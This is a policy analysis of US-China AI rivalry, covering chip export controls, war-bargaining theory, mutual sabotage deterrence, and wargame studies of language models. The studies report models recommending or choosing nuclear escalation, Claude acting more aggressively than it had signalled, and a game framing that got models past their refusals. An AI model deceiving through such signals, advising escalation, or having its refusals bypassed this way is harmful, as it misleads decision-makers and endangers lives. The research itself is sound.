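Export controls on AI chips come closest to testing the two models, because the United States has both tightened and loosened them. In October 2022, the Biden administration first restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025 it added a rule that would have capped chip sales to much of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May. In April 2025 the Trump administration also halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the controls, then allowed them again in July. That December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

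Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the controls in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in overseas data centers. The new licensing rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

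Beijing has retaliated against some of these measures. In December 2024, a day after Washington extended its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals the electronics industry needs. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and China soon announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which go into magnets and many electronic parts. Trump and Xi then agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

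A spiral theorist would point to the retaliation. A deterrence theorist would point to the truce and say that Washington, by giving ground under pressure, taught Beijing that pressure works. China's reaction to the H20 reversal fits neither model well. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, rather than relaxing or asking for something better. They also discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, apparently because they wanted those companies to use Chinese chips.

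That aim is older than the controls. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014. Its first round raised about 139 billion yuan, its second about 204 billion in 2019, and its third 344 billion in 2024. A spiral theorist would expect the jump after 2022, but the rounds were already growing.

The reaction to the November 2026 rule may be more informative, since the rule came at a delicate time. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales and that officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. The presidents still met that month, so the rule did not immediately derail the diplomacy.

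The controls have probably held back China's computing power. Chinese companies would have had little reason to rent American chips abroad, or to obtain Taiwanese dies through a proxy, if they could get enough good chips at home. These workarounds also show that the controls can be evaded, and House Democrats are now seeking records on a Singapore investigation that involves Nvidia. The effect on Chinese models is much harder to see, because they are only months behind. Nobody knows how good they would be without the controls, and Nvidia would have had a head start over Huawei even without them.

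The controls also affect China's incentives over Taiwan, where a war would probably stop the production of advanced chips. The more chips China buys from Taiwan's factories, the more it would lose, which gives Beijing a reason for restraint. Controls that cut Chinese companies off from the best of those chips weaken that reason. With such controls in place, a halt in production would also hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, and so might narrow the American lead. But China would lose far more than chips in a war, including trade and perhaps its fleet, and with less computing power it might be less confident of winning.

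Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. An article in War on the Rocks argues instead that "arms races do not cause war". It says that every war after a build-up happened because the side under attack was weak, and that caution in arming now would tempt Beijing to seize Taiwan or its outlying islands in one quick operation.

### What past arms races led to

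Researchers have tried to settle that disagreement by counting how many disputes became wars. In 1979 Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race appears above, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. To identify arms races, he multiplied the two sides' rates of growth in military spending. Paul Diehl tried to reproduce the result in 1983 and could not. One problem was that the product can be high when only one side is arming quickly. Growth of 20 percent on one side and 2 percent on the other gives 40, while 6 percent on both sides gives only 36. Wallace had also counted the world wars as many separate wars between pairs of states, and these supplied most of his evidence.

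Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested different measures of arms races on different sets of disputes. Arms races had a positive and statistically significant relationship with war in every combination, and removing the controversial cases from the world wars made little difference. The last row of the table shows one combination, using Diehl's measure.

| | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
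|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 86 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's difference could easily be chance, but a gap as large as Sample's would turn up by chance only about three times in ten thousand. On her figures, a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war if it follows an arms race, though roughly three out of four such disputes still end without war.

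All three studies start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that prevented a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and found no sign of deterrence. The association remained when they used a statistical model to allow for the possibility that hostility causes both the arming and the fighting. This is evidence against the claim in War on the Rocks, although no such model can account for every hidden cause.

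Military spending by itself seems less dangerous than arms races. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) compared spending and armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years. Spending had no measurable effect on conflict in the short run. A 12 percent rise in spending, about the average yearly change, was associated with a 2 percent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries in their data were in conflict 26 percent of the time, so the fall is about half a percentage point. The true fall may be somewhat larger, because countries that expect a war spend more beforehand, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is.

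Supporters of a democratic lead could cite another of Benmelech and Monteiro's results, that the same rise in spending went with a 3.6 percent fall in conflict in democracies and a 0.84 percent increase in autocracies. But most of the conflicts were civil wars, and the country-level data showed no effect on wars between states. When they looked at pairs of countries, higher joint spending went with less conflict ten years later, but only if they counted indirect conflicts, such as support for the other country's enemies. That sample contained just 61 conflicts.

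The studies of rival states seem the better guide to the United States and China, and they support the spiral model. How far they apply to AI is uncertain, because they measure troop numbers and military budgets, while most AI spending is civilian. They also suggest that the danger comes from arming combined with a serious dispute, which the two countries already have over Taiwan.

### Wars between smaller powers

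Great powers can also come into conflict by getting involved in other countries' wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that research on AI and war has neglected this route. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946. In Sudan, six outside states are involved, and Russian and American naval forces operate near each other.

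To estimate the danger of direct escalation, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the rate of smaller wars by the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that then escalate, and the share of those that nobody defuses. They don't put numbers on these factors, but invented ones can illustrate the formula. If there are 60 smaller wars a year, a tenth draw in great powers on opposite sides, and a twentieth of those start to escalate, there are 0.3 dangerous cases a year. A great-power war then breaks out about once in 67 years if diplomats defuse 95 percent of these cases, and about once in 33 years if they defuse 90 percent.

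AI could have that effect by giving leaders less time to decide and by filling a crisis with convincing fakes. During the Cold War, no proxy conflict became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this more to successful management than to low risk, since leaders could talk to each other, had hours to decide, and could choose not to treat an ally's actions as its patron's own.

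Smaller wars also feed the competition by showing which AI weapons work. A government that sees a rival's drones succeed in someone else's war has a reason to hurry. Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. The researchers judge that such wars are likely to speed up the race in military AI, but whether that leads to a great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favor attackers or defenders.

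The size of the overall effect is unknown. By calling an increase "likely", Kempkey and colleagues mean only that the risk probably goes up, and they warn against assuming that it goes up by much. They treat the routes separately, although bad information in one war may worsen tensions in another, and the spread of AI could be counted more than once because it appears in several routes. AI might also help verify what happened in a crisis, and deniable proxies may continue to let great powers avoid fighting each other. For their estimates, Kempkey and colleagues also assume that smaller states and armed groups will get capable AI, which open-weight models make easier, but they do not forecast when.

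## How an expected shift in power can lead to attack

Arms races between rivals often come before wars, but this does not explain why the rivals fight instead of settling. War costs lives and money, so both sides would have been better off agreeing at the start to the terms that end it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. His two main answers are that states hide how strong they are, and that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to hold back later. AI could make both problems worse.

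### Why states fight when they could bargain

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. State A has a 0.7 probability of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so any deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting. Such deals exist whenever war causes losses and the states can divide what they want. The lack of a world government to stop them, which many scholars have given as the reason states fight, explains why A can attack B but not why A would pass up a better deal.

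Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. The claimants could still avoid the losses of a war by drawing lots, with each side's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning the war, if each could trust the other to accept the result. Powell (2006) concludes that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, in which both sides would gain from a deal but cannot rely on each other to keep it.

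Private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not, can also prevent a deal. If A and B each expect to win 70 percent of the time, each will insist on at least 0.6, and no division of 1 can satisfy both. Talking does not resolve this because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither believes the other.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not persuade the Russians by telling them this, because they had no reason to believe it, and revealing its battle plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

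Military AI creates the same difficulty because progress happens largely out of sight, in datasets, private code and computing clusters, as Sarah Kreps writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A government might have an AI system that can shut down its rival's air defenses. If it proved this by revealing the flaw the system exploits, the rival would fix the flaw. So the government keeps quiet, and the rival continues to overestimate its defenses.

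AI could also make leaders less confident. Fearon, in the same collection, notes that a general who suspects an enemy has hacked his systems will doubt that any complex operation will go as planned. If both sides have that doubt, each may be slightly less likely to attack.

Better information might also help less than the theory implies. A rational leader whose enemy refuses to back down should wonder whether the enemy is stronger than it looks. In 1995 Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way during a crisis. Overconfidence may come as much from poor judgment as from secrets. If so, governments could misjudge each other's AI even with good data. Erik Gartzke's 1999 reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rivals can face the same uncertainty and still settle, so whether a particular dispute becomes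 a war is essentially a matter of chance.

### When the stronger side cannot promise restraint

The commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides have complete information. Suppose a good worth 1 is at stake in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps it from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second. It would lose 0.1 in value from fighting a war in either period.

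- Attacking now yields 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
- Peace yields at most 1 in the first period, if the rising state gives up everything. In the second period, fighting would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the declining state, so the rising state need not offer it anything. The total is 1.0.

The declining state attacks even though both states would prefer a certain deal to war. If the declining state received 0.7 in each period, it would get 1.4 in total and the rising state 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war. But once the second period came, the rising state would have no reason to hand over 0.7, and both states know this from the start.

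If the declining state's later chance of winning is instead 0.5, the rising state will have to offer it 0.4 in the second period, because that is what fighting would be worth. Peace then yields the declining state up to 1.4, more than the 1.3 it would get by attacking now, so the bargain holds. It would fail if the later chance of winning were below 0.4.

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army and what it would let Russia do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise moderation there, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts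 that it alone caused the First World War, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

The length of the contest greatly affects the incentive to attack. Fearon's own model continues indefinitely. If each state values every future period at nine-tenths of the one before, and the cost of war is still 0.1, a fall in the declining state's chances of winning from 70 to 66 percent is enough to make attacking the better choice. A government that expects to catch up with the leader in AI within a year therefore has much less reason to attack than one that expects to be subordinate forever.

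A declining state has no reason to attack if war would be destructive enough. If war in the two-period example reduced the attacker's payoff by 0.5 instead of 0.1, attacking would yield only 0.9, and the declining state would do better to accept 1 now and nothing later. A nuclear war would reduce the payoff by far more.

The rising state can also avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. When European powers gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, they sometimes let their rivals take some too. Sharing chips or models would be the equivalent in AI. But a concession that makes the other side stronger can create the same kind of power shift it was meant to offset. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

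A preemptive attack, unlike a preventive one, happens when striking first improves a state's odds. Suppose A would win 70 percent of the time if it struck first and 40 percent if it struck second, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the stakes by fighting. A would then need at least 60 percent of the stakes to refrain from attacking and B would need at least 50 percent, so no division would keep both from attacking. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, because European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. His argument would be less reassuring if AI gave attackers a large new advantage within a few months.

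### Who might attack over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which a state might be tempted to attack as AGI approaches. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, and thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

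The two-period model suggests one reason. In one case, a state with a monopoly would win a war 90 percent of the time now but only 50 percent once its rival catches up. Attacking yields 1.7, and peace at most 1.4. In another, a state that is level with its rival would win 50 percent of the time now but only 10 percent if the rival gets AGI first. Attacking yields 0.9, and peace up to 1.0. Both states expect their chance of winning to fall by 40 percentage points, but only the monopolist attacks, because only it is strong enough now. If this is right, the leader is the state most likely to strike.

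The American analyst Jacob Stokes has written that the United States should, in certain circumstances, consider attacking the data centers behind a Chinese AGI system, even before China has finished building it. He acknowledges that planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war. Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it was already fighting the United States and was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

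Leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than its actual capabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants, led by a simulated US national security adviser, discussed how to respond to an AGI crisis. Those who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the theory, but people who already favor force may be quicker to see such an advantage.

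Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would like policymakers to understand how powerful AI may become, but if Burdette and Demelash are right, convincing them could make war more likely (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). He writes that keeping policymakers ignorant sounds crazy, but that the argument against it is not ironclad. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could strengthen the pressure to act early, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they do not know.

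### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that under MAIM, rivals would respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage. *Children of War*, a post on LessWrong, describes how the response would escalate from cyberattacks to physical tampering and finally to strikes on data centers.

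If the threat worked, no state would make the bid, and the shift in power that makes preventive war attractive would never come. The threat might also stop a project that was about to lose control of its AI. It can work only if a rival notices the bid in time, is able to stop it, and convinces the leader that it would act despite the danger of retaliation.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think mutual sabotage would probably fail and the parallel with nuclear deterrence is weak. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an obvious event. Under MAIM, a state would have to interrupt gradual progress before it was complete, without knowing which training run would be decisive. If it struck too early, it could start a war over an ordinary commercial model. A later strike might achieve little, because the leader could have copied the finished model elsewhere.

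*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China would detect an American attempt to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) before it succeeded. It expects China to watch American projects closely and to have capable spies, and it doubts that American security could keep them out. This supports MAIM, but influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Even if the Chinese government knew every detail of an American project, it might not think the project worth sabotaging until it was too late.

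Sabotage may also be hard to limit. Under MAIM, it is supposed to remain only a threat, but in Root's basic game both sides carry it out, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation even less stable.

Later proposals try to make an attack less attractive. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, drawing on the changes that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less to fear from falling behind.

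Resilient data centers are difficult to combine with MAIM. They are harder to sabotage, so a leader that protects itself well also makes its rival's threats less believable. MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, much as nuclear deterrence depends on cities staying vulnerable. Few governments would leave their most valuable industry exposed on purpose, particularly when criminals and terrorists could attack it too.

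### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

The fear of a permanent loss of power depends largely on the claim that a state could use AI to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. In his 2025 essay, Fearon argues this is unlikely. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Before 1945, a small country without a powerful ally would have been nearly helpless. Even if American AI produced enormous economic growth, the United States still could not safely invade China.

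Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A serious crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear destruction. The weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape this situation, a state would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or be able to block almost any attack. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it required a thousand independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, there would be only a 37 percent chance that all of them worked. A good plan would tolerate some failures, but the attacker could not know how many, and a single missed submarine could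 destroy several cities.

The defender also has many ways to respond. It can disconnect its nuclear command systems from other networks and confuse sensors with decoys. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships cannot follow. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

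If Fearon is right, preventive war is a poor choice for both sides. The country ahead in AI could not safely disarm its rival, and the country behind would keep enough power to resist demands on its vital interests. His argument is strongest against the idea that a lead in AI would let one country rule all others. AI could still help a state win a smaller contest. For example, Fearon mentions that China might use AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

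Fearon also allows that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed before the defender has adapted. He thinks a planned attack would remain unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. In the same collection, Miles Brundage raises the danger that a state could attack if it believed its deterrent was about to fail. This could happen even if Fearon is right about the technology.

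### Whether faster progress would help

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster transition would shorten that period if governments could see some of each other's progress, such as test results and the scale of training runs. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

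This argument addresses private information but not the commitment problem. If both governments can see that one of them will be far stronger next year, the other has more reason to attack now than if it were unsure. A faster shift can also make an attack more likely. In the two-period example, a drop from 0.7 to 0.1 in one step prevents a bargain, whereas a gradual decline might leave room for a concession at each stage. A very sudden breakthrough could instead leave rivals no time to organize an attack, but a government that feared such a breakthrough might attack before it happened.

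Kreps recognizes that openness may be hard to achieve, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could be at a disadvantage. She expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that computers would outperform people at almost every valuable computer-based task by the end of 2027. Brundage thinks haste is itself dangerous. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their published policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

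### How a leader could promise restraint

In defending MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reply that a leading state could try to earn that trust. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They think this would be in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war would be terrible for the country even if it won. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

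A public promise would be the simplest approach, but it may not be enough. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by trampling a rival and lose 10 by breaking its word. It will promise restraint, wait until it is strong enough, and then break the promise. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so the rival cannot use it to tell the two apart. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other states could punish the United States only if they kept enough power to do so.

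A sincere promise might not last either. Governments change, and leaders with overwhelming power may develop new aims. The government would also have to reassure rivals about AI built by companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as evidence of American state power.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Unlike a promise, these steps limit what a future government can do, whatever it wants. They also discuss writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, building hardware that prevents AI from gaining certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who may take the country to war. Some of their ideas, such as AI that automatically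 degrades, depend on technology that does not yet exist. A rival would also have little reason to trust a technical limit unless it ruled out a secret copy without the limit.

A rival does not need to be certain that a promise will hold to refrain from attacking, however. In the two-period example, the declining state attacks because it expects nothing in the second period. If the rising state gives up everything in the first period and promises an even split in the second, the declining state needs to think the promise only 60 percent likely to hold, because 60 percent of 0.5 makes up the missing 0.3.

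Real governments would also doubt whether the danger exists. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a 40 percent chance that the United States would get that advantage if it can, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then use it to trample China. Multiplied together, these put the risk of China being trampled at 10 percent. If American restraint halves the last figure, the risk falls to 5 percent, which might be too low to justify a war.

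The guarantee also needs to last only until the rival catches up. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by only months. If leads stay that short, a guarantee of a year or two could be enough. But if AI systems began to improve themselves and the lead kept growing, the guarantee would have to bind future presidents.

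## What AI does to decisions in a crisis

A war can also begin without anyone planning it. In a crisis, each side may fear that the other is about to attack, and one may strike first for that reason. AI can play a part in all four steps that leaders must take in such a crisis: finding out what is happening, working out what it means, considering their options and giving an order.

### From the sensor to the order

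The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. In the 2026 war on Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A fuller picture can calm a crisis, for example by showing that a rival's missile launchers have not left their base. But the picture can be wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

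Those figures are old, and the software may be much better now. But even a very accurate system would give mostly false alarms about rare events. Suppose a rival prepares an attack on one day in a thousand, and a warning system catches every real case but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other days. In a thousand days it will give about eleven warnings, ten of them false.

AI also helps analyze what sensors and spies collect. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarize documents. A good summary could bring an official the one report that contradicts the others, but a bad one could repeat an error from an old database without showing where it came from. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US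 official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who warns that small design flaws can have outsized effects when software does so much of this work.

At the next step, Maven can suggest targets, rank them and propose ways to strike them. Software might give steadier advice than frightened people. In 1988, for example, the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But fear can also hold leaders back. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) thinks that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved in the Cuban missile crisis, and that language models may lack anything like it.

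The last step is action, where AI's main attraction is speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools helped American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A government could use the hours it saves to think, but if it expects its rival to act within minutes, it may feel that it has to act first.

Speed can also make signals harder to read. If a drone crosses a border, the other side may not know whether a president or a program sent it. Payne cites work by James Johnson, who argues that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signaling that nuclear stability depends on. He also cites an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggests that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. That reduced control might also make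 the threat harder for a government to call off after a mistake.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. The crises ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival.

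On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced its intended action (its signal) and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one. The program told only that model that the change was an accident. If the chance is 10 percent, a model that chooses ten nuclear-level actions has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games.

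The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation, as a share of the times it played.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and strategic threats in 76 percent. The 95 percent figure may be too high, because he counted every action at or above a given rung of the escalation ladder and placed the threat of a strategic attack above tactical use. A model that jumped straight to the threat would count as having used a tactical weapon, even if it never fired one.

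Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, by turn 4 of a game about the fear of a first strike. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's two cases to accidents in his main text, but some of his footnotes describe them as choices. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19, the last, it ordered several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an all-out attack.

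GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other two models rose from zero to 75 percent. Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 percent. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

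No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of all actions. After 268 nuclear threats and strikes, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, where its signals mattered most, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time, and its opponents did not adjust.

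The game's rules probably explain part of this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a big enough gain won the game. A bargain that leaves both sides better off than war, like those in Fearon's model, could not count as a success for both. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every point. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, so his rates may not hold for current systems.

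### Asking models for advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier experiments, both from 2024, in which language models showed a tendency to escalate. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the details of the scenario.

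Jensen and colleagues, who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models to advise a government instead of leading one. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times.

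The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of their answers on escalation, but nuclear threats were much more common. Together, nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. A model's five answers all matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Some variation is normal because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes answers less predictable. But an official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking twice. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't guarantee caution.

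The country the models advised affected their answers more than the added sentences did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. The added sentences, which said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

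Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed only the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with a neighbor, Beta, over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win, and a launch would bring immediate victory without retaliation. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages, for versions in which Alpha was losing, level or far ahead.

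When Alpha was far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. The rates were 93 percent in English and 17 percent in Japanese when the two countries were level, and 97 and 90 percent when Alpha was losing. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was far ahead, in 13 percent of runs compared with 53 percent in English. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

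Touchent then tested whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning was responsible. When Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time with an English prompt and an instruction to reason in English. With the same prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it launched 37 percent of the time. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched 80 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from 93. The reasoning language therefore seems to matter more. But the instruction to reason in English had raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, so small changes in wording can matter as much as a change of language.

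### What such experiments can show

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and the results have almost nothing in common.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Told to win, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of answers |

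These rates are not strictly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to escalate and Payne's figures include the higher threats. Still, the gap is far too wide for any single number to describe how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike. That depends mostly on what the prompt rewards and omits.

The stakes were also fictional, and models may treat a game differently from a real decision. Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game framing allows the models to be compared, but it also removes a safeguard that a real user might run into.

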